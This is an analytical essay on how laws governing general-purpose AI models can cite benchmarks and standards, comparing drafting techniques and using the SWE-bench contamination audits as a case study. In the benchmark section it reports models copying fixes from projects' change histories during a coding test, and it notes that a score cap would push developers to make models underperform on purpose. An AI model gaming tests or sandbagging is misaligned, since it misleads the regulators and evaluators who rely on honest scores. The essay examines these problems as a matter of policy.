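# Referring to benchmarks and standards in laws on general-purpose AI models

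## What laws ask of general-purpose models, and the terms needed

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of these models, with heavier duties for the most capable ones. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed mainly at the largest developers, and a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add national rules. Under all of these texts, developers are supposed to find out whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, but none of the texts names a test that developers have to run.

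A practical reason for the gap is that a statute has to work for years as written, while a test of AI models can stop being useful within months. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, contrast the image-recognition tests of the early deep-learning era, which stayed useful for years, with current tests, which go from impossible to solved within months. Once every leading model scores near the maximum, the results no longer show which model is more capable. They consider a new test too easy to be useful if the best model already scores 80%, and think leading models should initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a good one. These figures are practitioners' rules of thumb rather than measurements, but one of their examples is hard to dispute. MMLU, a broad exam of professional knowledge that developers once treated as the gold standard, no longer challenges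 the best models.

A law can take longer to come into force than a test stays useful. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the act that December and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the first version had named a difficult test, that test could have become useless before any developer was required to run it.

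Lawmakers have mostly required evaluation without specifying what it must involve. El Filali and Bedar agree that detailed rules would soon be obsolete, but they also point out that leaving the content open lets developers define their own legal duty while specialists still disagree about how to evaluate a model.

### The terms

The EU AI Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for models such as Claude and Gemini. It classes the most capable or most widely used of them as models with systemic risk. American drafters start from the term *foundation model*. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted statute, defines this as a model trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

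A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions, usually scored by a program that checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. *Model evaluation* is a broader term for any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It includes benchmarks, trials with human participants, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. If three virologists spend a week trying to get a dangerous protocol out of a model, they are conducting a model evaluation, even though the result couldn't be listed on a leaderboard.

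A *standard* is a written specification agreed by a recognised body, such as the international organisation ISO or its European counterparts CEN and CENELEC. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work on AI, but contains no questions to put to a model. *Best practice* is whatever competent developers in the field do at the time. Unlike a standard, it has no author, number or date, and in a dispute somebody has to prove what it is. In the opening findings of SB 53, for example, the California legislature describes publishing frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which the state laws define as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures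 more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

The last two terms concern outsiders. An *external evaluator* tests the model itself. For example, a biosecurity laboratory might measure whether novices get further with a procedure when the model helps them. A *compliance audit* is an outside check of whether a developer did what its framework or the law requires. If a developer promised in its framework to test hacking ability before every release, the auditor looks for the test record, its date and the name of whoever approved the release, and may never use the model.

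People who write about these laws do not always keep the terms apart. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois statute, has a headline about the first state mandate for third-party "audits of AI models", but the audit it describes is of compliance with the section on frameworks. The word "benchmark" also has more than one meaning. In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsors, the "benchmark" for outside assessors is a legal test that weighs a model's benefits against its risks, without tasks or a score.

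### Three jobs for a reference

A legal reference to a test or standard can serve one of three purposes, and wording that suits one may not work for another.

A benchmark can help decide which models a law covers. The EU does this partly by capability, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 51 AI Act*, a law firm's copy of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the authorities judge with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". Because that test is hard to apply in advance, the Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, though a provider may argue that its model is an exception. In the American texts, coverage depends on computation and money, not benchmarks. Their computation threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations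 would ordinarily be subject to the EU's extra duties but fall outside all the American texts.

Thresholds like these also go out of date, and the laws differ in who may change them. The European Commission can change the EU threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only send recommendations to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes this limit, saying the law "lacks updateability".

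Laws also use benchmarks and standards to state what a developer must do. Article 55 of the AI Act regulates the quality of testing by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, and to comply with that framework. It does not require the developer to adopt any particular standard. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses slightly stricter wording, requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same matters.

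Supporters and critics of the Californian wording largely accept that the field still lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends disclosure for this reason, arguing that published frameworks and incident reports will give lawmakers the information to write better rules later. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law that empowers agencies to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. Both expect firmer rules to grow out of what developers now do, but they disagree on whether an agency should already have the power to write them.

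A reference can also settle how a developer shows that it has met its duty. In the EU, providers may rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, until a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request) is published. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat it as having met its duty, as far as the standard covers that duty, unless someone shows otherwise. A provider that follows neither the code nor the standard has to convince the Commission by "alternative adequate means".

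The state laws have a more limited version of the same mechanism. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer that declares it will follow that document then counts as meeting the state's reporting rules. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version before the final one, a designated federal text can stand in for the whole act, but only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the act's.

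The harm done by an outdated threshold or test depends on its role in the law. If a threshold is outdated, the law applies to the wrong developers. If the law requires developers to run an outdated test, they waste effort, though a careful developer can run better tests alongside it. An outdated test is worse when passing it counts as proof of compliance, because it protects a developer whose model nobody has examined properly.

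### Five texts compared

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. "Operations" means computing operations used in training.

| Text | Status | Who is covered | Words for tests or standards | Outside assessment required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Rules for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025; the Code is voluntary | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Not by the Act; the Code commits signatories to external evaluation, with exceptions |
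| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only with annual revenue above $500 million | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | No; developers disclose how far third parties took part |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Nearly the same list | No; same disclosure |
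| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | Same list as California | Yes: yearly compliance audit from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, in House committee; sponsor is rewriting it | Models above 10²⁶ operations; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | "widely-accepted" approaches, best practices, frameworks and methods | Would require a yearly compliance audit, plus licensed assessors for the top tier |

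The three state laws are similar, and DLA Piper sees them as an emerging de facto national standard. They differ on outside assessment. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act included a third-party audit, but the final version dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois legislators included one in their law. Recital 114 of the AI Act leaves the choice open, mentioning "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

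The text of the FRONTIER Act is still changing. The table follows the version introduced on 23 July 2026, whose lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That version would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary names the Californian, New York and Illinois statutes as the target. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but no full text had followed by the end of that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress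 ends in early January 2027.

### Why the yardstick and the assessor belong together

The last two columns of the table concern what counts as good enough testing and who checks it. Lawmakers often debate these questions separately, but an answer to one is of little use without an answer to the other.

In Illinois, the auditor must report whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, part of which concerns industry-consensus best practices. Where the industry has reached no consensus, the auditor can confirm that the framework has a passage on the subject, but competent auditors could disagree about whether the passage is any good. The EU instead uses the phrase "state of the art", which is demanding on paper. But a provider that tests its own model decides first what the phrase means, and its reading stands until the AI Office, the Commission department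 that enforces these rules, challenges it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, sets a broad legal standard and has private assessors propose the tests. Developers in its top tier, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence. The standard is risk mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan with the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use and its method for keeping them current. The Under Secretary for AI Security, a Commerce Department official, would decide whether every element of the plan is adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if advances in technology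 make the assessor's methods outdated.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". This flexibility is an advantage over naming a benchmark in the law, but it also moves the hardest judgement from the legislature to a licensing office. Two licensed assessors could use different tests on similar models, leaving the public unable to compare the results.

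The design also assumes that suitable assessors will come forward, which is disputed. Virginia has told its officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible before the state builds one, according to DLA Piper. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act allowed for this doubt by setting a deadline that never arrives if no organisation qualifies. A top-tier developer must hire an assessor within a year of the first licence to an IVO with capacity to take on the work, or within 90 days of entering the tier, whichever is later.

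## Six ways a law can refer to a test or a standard

The FRONTIER Act would let licensed assessors propose the tests. Drafters who want to settle more in the law itself can choose among six techniques. These differ mainly in who decides what counts as an adequate test: the legislature, the test's publisher, an agency, a court, a standards body or the developer. Drafters can also combine techniques, as the EU did in Article 55 of the AI Act.

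### The techniques and their wording

A *static reference* adopts one dated edition of a test or standard. *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case in the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a standard for crushed rock, EN 13242:2002. That standard required laboratories to measure sulphur by the method in EN 1744-1:1998. The year 1998 makes the reference static, so a better method published in 2005 would have had no legal effect until somebody amended the 2002 text.

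A *dynamic reference* adopts whichever version of a text is current when the law is applied. A drafter might write "the edition of ISO/IEC 42001 current on the day testing begins". The power in California's SB 53 to designate a federal text on incident reporting comes close to this. According to AGORA's copy, the state's emergency services office must revoke a designation if the federal text stops being either roughly equivalent to the state's rules or stricter than them. This safeguard makes sense only if the federal text can change after the designation.

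Some drafters cite a standard without giving its year or mentioning later editions. The EU's 2014 tobacco directive gives only the numbers of the ISO standards for measuring tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. In ISO documents, an undated reference means the latest edition, but a court does not have to read a statute that way.

With an *amendable list*, the legislature names tests or thresholds and lets an agency change them. For example, the Commission can change the EU's systemic-risk threshold and benchmarks. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, in Hannes Snellman's copy, requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The European Parliament or the Council can block a change by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time. A drafter could do the same for tests: "A developer shall run every test in Schedule 1. The agency may amend Schedule 1 by regulation."

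A *general clause* sets the required quality of testing but leaves the content open. The main example for AI models is the phrase "reflecting the state of the art" in Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act. The clause applies from the first day even if no standardised protocol exists, and regulators and courts later decide what it required.

Under a *presumption of conformity*, developers who follow a particular text are presumed to comply with the law, but they are not required to follow it. The AI Act applies this presumption to harmonised standards only after the EU has cited them in its Official Journal, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* shows. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the presumption to European product safety law and contrasts it with the approach in the EU's data protection and platform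 laws.

Until harmonised standards are published, Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code of Practice, which has a weaker effect. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, but according to the European Commission, codes lack the legal presumption of compliance that comes with harmonised standards. The Commission also reports that the standards now in preparation focus on high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act that covers uses such as recruitment. Providers of general-purpose models still have no harmonised standard to follow.

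The EU changed the status of codes in July 2026. The Act originally let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) replaced the paragraph that allowed this. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the legal duties and publishes its assessment. It can still write common rules if a code proves inadequate, but it can no longer use approval to extend a code to companies that did not sign.

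The last technique is a *duty to disclose*, as in SB 53's rule on frameworks. Despite the word "incorporating" in its text, the rule does not turn any standard into law. A developer can drop a test from its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. For the report that accompanies a new model, the statute only encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

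### Certainty, speed, control and enforcement

| Technique | Legal certainty | Speed of updating | Democratic control | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static reference | High | Slow: the legislature must act again | Strong | Easy: did the developer run the test? |
| Dynamic reference | High on any one day, low over time | As fast as the publisher | Weak | Easy once everyone knows the edition |
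| Amendable list | High | Usually months | Moderate: an agency decides within limits | Easy |
| General clause | Low | Immediate in principle | The legislature sets the aim; others fill in the rest | Hard: needs expert evidence |
| Presumption of conformity | High for those who follow the text | Often years for a standard, less for a code | Mixed: private drafting, public review | Easy for followers; hard against a poor standard |
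| Duty to disclose | High on what to publish, low on what to test | As fast as the developer | Weak over the choice of tests | Easy for missing reports; little recourse over weak tests |

The table makes static references look more democratic than they are in a fast-moving field. Legislators control the text they vote on, but not how much it will still achieve a year later. With an amendable list, they give up some control over the text for more control over its later effect. They would make a similar trade with the agency-set standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation favours, which could turn practices from companies' own commitments into minimum safety measures.

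The main objection to harmonised standards is also about democratic control. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the European consumer groups ANEC and BEUC argue that civil society is not heard enough in standards committees, and that the AI Act blurred the line between what legislators must decide and what they may leave to standards bodies. They want a system in which "no delegation of lawmaking takes place". Their objection is strongest where a standard contains a value judgement. For example, a committee of engineers may be well placed to decide how to score answers about virology, but it has no special authority to decide how much pandemic risk the public should accept.

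A harmonised standard is legally voluntary, but most companies would probably follow even a mediocre one rather than have to convince the Commission by other means that they comply.

Standards are also slow to arrive. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the first harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC are expected in 2026. The Commission will then review them before they are cited in the Official Journal. The July 2026 regulation lists the "delayed preparation of standards" for high-risk systems among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected.

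As a fallback for such delays, *Article 41* of the Act allows the European Commission to write "common specifications", which create a presumption of conformity just as a harmonised standard does. The Commission must first have asked the standards bodies for a standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. It must also expect that no suitable standard will be cited within a reasonable period. These conditions protect the standards bodies' role, but they also prevent the Commission from using the fallback quickly.

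### Limits in EU law

Some of these techniques give private bodies real power, and EU law limits how much legislators may give them. The oldest limit comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment about a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run the levy. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could review their use against objective criteria, but not a discretion wide enough to amount to making policy.

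Most AI evaluations involve both executive work and policymaking. A laboratory does executive work when it counts correct answers under a fixed rule, but it makes policy when it decides what score makes a model too dangerous to release. An EU law that automatically adopted the laboratory's future decisions would be open to challenge. It is less clear how strictly courts would apply *Meroni* here. Hofmann's *Global Standards in EU law* examines whether they have used the conditions for delegation to assess outside standards at all.

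*James Elliott* shows what kind of public control has satisfied the Court of Justice. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether EU judges could interpret a standard written by a private body. The Court of Justice answered that they could, because a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference. It stressed that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the drafting. The Commission had to approve the work programme, analyse any proposed additions, receive yearly progress reports and confirm that the final drafts matched its request. A benchmark on a company's website has not gone through this process.

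The harmonised standard in this case also took its sulphur test from another standard, which CEN had adopted without a Commission request. A future AI standard could easily cite a benchmark that no public body has examined. To know what a standard requires, drafters therefore have to follow its references down to the actual test.

The Court also limited what a presumption of conformity does. James Elliott Construction was suing its supplier over the quality of the rock, and the Court held that the presumption did not bind a judge in such a contract dispute. The judge could accept proof by other test methods, because the construction products directive was meant only to let goods circulate freely. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that followed a harmonised standard might be safe from the regulator and still lose to a customer in court. But the AI Act also aims to protect health, safety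 and fundamental rights, so a court might treat its presumption differently.

Once standards are part of the law, citizens have a claim to read them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the organisations, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. One academic quoted in Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) said that buying the full set of standards behind a law can cost hundreds of euros. Another expected the ruling to affect CEN and CENELEC, which fund part of their work by selling standards. According to the National Board of Trade Sweden's *Uncertainty in standardisation*, ISO and its electrical counterpart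 IEC have sued over the Commission's view that even international standards must be fully accessible.

A dispute about cigarettes shows what can happen when a law names a test directly. The official ISO method leaves open the ventilation holes in cigarette filters, which smokers tend to cover with their fingers and lips. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that when the Dutch public health institute covered the holes, it measured up to 26 times the permitted amount of tar. A youth anti-smoking foundation and 14 other organisations went to court. According to the press release on the judgment, *Filter cigarettes* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022), the ISO method was valid and bound manufacturers, but did not bind the general public because the EU had never published it in the Official Journal.

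That seemed to leave room for challenges based on better tests, but the Court narrowed it in April 2026. Baldari (2026) reports that any interested party must have free and effective access to the ISO methods to check cigarettes. If they have it, nobody can use another method to dispute that a cigarette complies, even though the ISO methods are still not published in the Official Journal. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) gives the same account. Since 2014, the directive had allowed the Commission to adapt the measuring methods to scientific developments. A reference that an agency can amend is thus of little use if the agency does not use that power.

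These rulings create a particular problem for tests on biological weapons. If the questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a would-be attacker gets a list of useful problems. But members of the public cannot repeat a test without its questions. The law could name a public protocol that sets out who writes the questions, how testers put them to the model and how they score the answers, while a trusted laboratory keeps the questions secret. No court has yet decided whether that would count as effective access.

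### Limits in US law

The US Constitution also restricts delegation to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Later cases allowed private bodies to help write rules as long as a public agency stayed in charge. The Court applied that approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding a telephone and internet subsidy fund that a private company helps administer because the federal agency kept the power to decide.

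A federal AI law that relied on an industry body's benchmarks would be safer from legal challenge if it let an agency reject or amend them as well as approve them. In a law on horse racing, Congress let a private authority write safety rules that the Federal Trade Commission could check only for consistency with the statute. A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the commission change the rules itself.

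Federal agencies also need approval from the Office of the Federal Register to refer to outside documents in their regulations. Under part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (1 CFR part 51), that approval covers only the edition approved, not later revisions, and the document must be reasonably available to the people it affects. In practice, an agency that incorporates a benchmark into a regulation makes a static reference, and has to start a new procedure when the benchmark changes.

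The rule applies to agencies, so Congress could still write a dynamic reference into a statute, subject to the constitutional limits. States follow their own constitutions, and some state courts have refused to let a legislature adopt future editions of a private code in advance, because the legislators could not know what they were enacting. A state drafter who wants later editions to apply would be wise to have a state agency adopt each one.

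American courts have been less direct than the EU's about the right to read such documents. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), three standards organisations sued the non-profit that later won in Luxembourg, because it had posted standards online that governments had incorporated into law. The federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of incorporated standards was fair use, an exception to copyright. It did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, or require the publishers to provide free copies. A company whose benchmark became part of a regulation could still own the copyright, but would have trouble stopping a non-profit from publishing the parts that had legal force.

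SB 53 avoids most of these problems by letting the developer choose the standards for its own framework. The state therefore delegates no power to whoever writes the standards, but it also gives up any say over which ones the developer chooses.

### One duty drafted six ways

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test, before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An institute publishes an invented benchmark, the Biosecurity Protocol Test (BPT), with several hundred questions on planning work with dangerous pathogens. A higher score means that the model gives more useful help. The duty could take any of these forms:

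| Technique | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Static reference | "Before release, a developer shall run the BPT, version 1.0, and report the score to the agency." |
| Dynamic reference | "Before release, a developer shall run the version of the BPT current on the day testing begins, and report the score to the agency." |
| Amendable list | "Before release, a developer shall run every test in Schedule 1 and report the scores. The agency may amend Schedule 1 by regulation." Schedule 1 at first contains only BPT 1.0. |
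| General clause | "Before release, a developer shall test, by methods reflecting the state of the art, whether the model gives material help in making biological weapons." |
| Presumption of conformity | The general clause, plus: "The agency shall presume that a developer has met this duty if it follows a designated standard." The standard prescribes BPT 1.0. |
| Duty to disclose | "A developer shall publish how it tests whether its models give material help in making biological weapons, and shall follow what it publishes." |

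The law takes effect in month zero, when the BPT still separates stronger models from weaker ones. In month nine the BPT becomes saturated, meaning every leading model scores near the maximum. The score can no longer distinguish a model that saves a trained virologist some time from one that could guide a beginner. A harder test appears in month fifteen.

The static reference works well for the first nine months, because every developer runs the same test and the agency can compare the results. After that, developers still run BPT 1.0 because the law requires it, but they learn almost nothing from it. The new test has no legal effect until the legislature acts. New York took nine months to go from first passing its RAISE Act to signing the rewrite. At that pace, an amendment introduced in month fifteen would become law in month twenty-four, so the required test would have been informative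 for nine of those twenty-four months.

Under the dynamic reference, nothing changes in month nine, because the institute has no new version. The effect in month fifteen depends on who published the harder test. If the institute published it as BPT 2.0, the duty switches to it at once, and the required test is useful for eighteen months out of twenty-four. If a rival laboratory published it under another name, the law still requires the BPT. The drafter has tied the duty to one publisher, which might lose its funding or make the test easier under pressure from the companies whose models are tested. Developers would also need a transition rule, so that a new version published the day before a release did not force them to start again.

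The amendable list lets the agency respond to either test. This example assumes that the agency needs three months to prepare a change and that legislators then have three months to object. If the agency acts as soon as the BPT is saturated, it can remove the BPT by month fifteen. If it starts work on the harder test in month fifteen, it can add that test by month twenty-one. The required test is then useful for twelve of the twenty-four months. An American agency that has to publish a proposal and answer comments would often need longer. Under this draft, if the agency removes the BPT before a successor is ready, Schedule 1 is empty and developers have no duty to test at all.

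The general clause has no such gap. Once the BPT is saturated, a developer that relies on that test alone is arguably breaking the law, since the developer could still hire biologists to probe the model or run a trial with novices. But a violation would be hard to prove. Between months nine and fifteen, the agency would need expert witnesses to show that these methods were the state of the art, and the developer would find others to disagree. After month fifteen, the two sides could argue about when the new test became established. The agency might need a long investigation to tell a developer that tested well for all twenty-four months from one that did so for only nine.

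With the presumption, the careless developer has a better defence. It can follow the designated standard, run BPT 1.0 and present the result as proof of compliance, and the agency then has to show that it did not comply. A developer that switches to the better test loses its automatic protection unless it also runs the old one. The developer can usually rely on the designation until the agency withdraws it. In the EU, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. The saturation of a test does not automatically trigger any of these steps.

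Disclosure produces the widest spread in what developers do. One developer replaces the BPT in month ten with a trial by outside biologists and explains why. Another keeps the BPT for the full two years and publishes its near-perfect scores, and both comply with the law. Researchers and journalists can compare the two and criticise the second developer, which may be enough to change its behaviour. The agency, however, has no violation to pursue unless the developer broke its own framework or made a false statement.

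All six drafts require only testing. If a draft also set a maximum score, for instance by banning the release of any model that scores above 60%, every leading model would be over the limit by month nine. The agency would then have to either stop all releases because of a test that no longer distinguishes between the models, or grant exemptions to everyone. Developers would also have a strong reason to train their models to do badly on this test.

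### The case for naming a benchmark anyway

The best argument for naming a benchmark is that it makes results comparable. If developers choose their own tests, one may report that its model solved 40% of a set of problems and another that its model gave novices "limited uplift" in a trial, and nobody can say which model is more dangerous. Product regulators face the same problem. In its instructions for the standard in *James Elliott*, the Commission told the drafters that they should generally refer to only one method for each characteristic of a product. If they allowed several, they had to justify doing so or show how the results corresponded.

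A named test also reduces discretion, since developers cannot choose whichever test flatters them and officials cannot invent a stricter one after a company has fallen out of favour. Compliance is also easy to check. A junior official can confirm that a developer ran BPT 1.0 and filed the score, and an agency with access to the model can repeat the test. Under a general clause, the same agency might need several specialists just to decide whether there is a case.

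In the example, these advantages last nine months. Even then, naming the benchmark is not enough to make scores comparable. El Filali and Bedar report that small details of how testers format a question can shift scores substantially, so the law or a document under it would have to specify the prompts, the tools available to the model and the number of attempts. After saturation, the scores are still comparable but nearly the same. Because the agency has no discretion, it cannot ask for something better, and the easy check confirms only that developers have completed a formality. The cigarette case suggests that this situation can last much longer than fifteen months.

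The argument therefore supports naming a benchmark as a minimum requirement, in a list that an agency can change, alongside a general duty that does not depend on the benchmark. A draft might read: "A developer shall test, by methods reflecting the state of the art, whether the model gives material help in making biological weapons. The tests shall include those in Schedule 1. Running those tests does not by itself satisfy this duty. A test leaves Schedule 1 twelve months after its addition unless the agency renews it."

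Under this wording, the agency gets comparable scores for the first nine months. Between months nine and twelve, developers waste some effort on a saturated test, which is a minor problem if they are also testing in other ways. The BPT drops off the list in month twelve without anyone having to act, and the duty to test continues. The harder test joins the list in month twenty-one. Developers would object, with some justification, that they can do everything on the list and still break the law. The agency could ease that concern by publishing guidance on what else it expects, but it would need staff who can judge a biological evaluation. Without them, the general duty would also be hard to enforce.

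## Checking whether a public benchmark is fit for use in law

An agency that keeps a list of required tests will mostly be choosing from public benchmarks, which researchers build to compare models and developers use to advertise them. Before listing a benchmark, the agency can check whether it is still difficult for the best models, whether its questions have leaked, whether it is scored correctly, whether the score is informative about the harm in question, and how much the score depends on the tester's effort. The agency also has to predict what developers, and the models themselves, will do once the score has legal effect.

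### Saturation

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model saturation one question at a time. A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the capability of the best models, and useless if they all get it right or all get it wrong. Question *j* contributes φ(θⱼ − c)(1 − zⱼ), where θⱼ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, zⱼ measures how far the question has leaked on a scale from 0 to 1, and φ is a curve that peaks at zero. The benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of these contributions. As c rises, the easy questions stop contributing, and the benchmark comes to depend on a few hard ones.

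Scores on a public benchmark can rise quickly. The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Saturation is less of a problem when a law depends only on whether a model scores above a threshold. If legislators set the threshold at the level of a human expert and every leading model scores far above it, the test still correctly shows that the law covers all of them. Biology is close to this point. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that could serve as weapons. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, all above the human-expert reference. Higher scores are still possible, but the expert threshold no longer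 distinguishes between these models, so a regulator deciding which one needs the strictest safeguards would have to use a different criterion.

### Leaked questions and faulty scoring in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, often by accident. The model can then reproduce answers it could not have worked out.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass hidden software tests. OpenAI built the set by reviewing 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three engineers checking each task, and discarding the flawed ones. Developers then used it for a year and a half as a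 standard measure of models' coding ability.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns per task, to try to extract memorized material. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini could produce details of the task's description and the fix, including line numbers.

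The other reason is faulty scoring. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task, for example, failed any solution that lacked a function named `get_annotation`, although that name wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other problems.

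The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it had picked because o3 struggled with them. The technology news site The Decoder wrongly reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and did not cover the other 362. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so there was little room left for real progress. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which suggests that the model was partly relying on memory.

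The Decoder also pointed out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better. An agency therefore has reason to do its own audit, but OpenAI's evidence included its own model and benchmark, and the company published examples that others can check.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew that advice less than five months later, in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July. In a new audit, AI agents and a researcher had flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and engineers had flagged 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall. Some of these faults lower scores, as in the older benchmark, but others raise them because the hidden tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30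 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories during the test, which cleaner training data would not have prevented.

If a legislature had followed OpenAI's advice in February and written SWE-Bench Pro into a bill, it would probably still have been debating the bill when OpenAI withdrew that advice.

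### A line at 50%

Suppose a law imposes extra duties on any model that gets at least half the questions right on a 200-question biology test.

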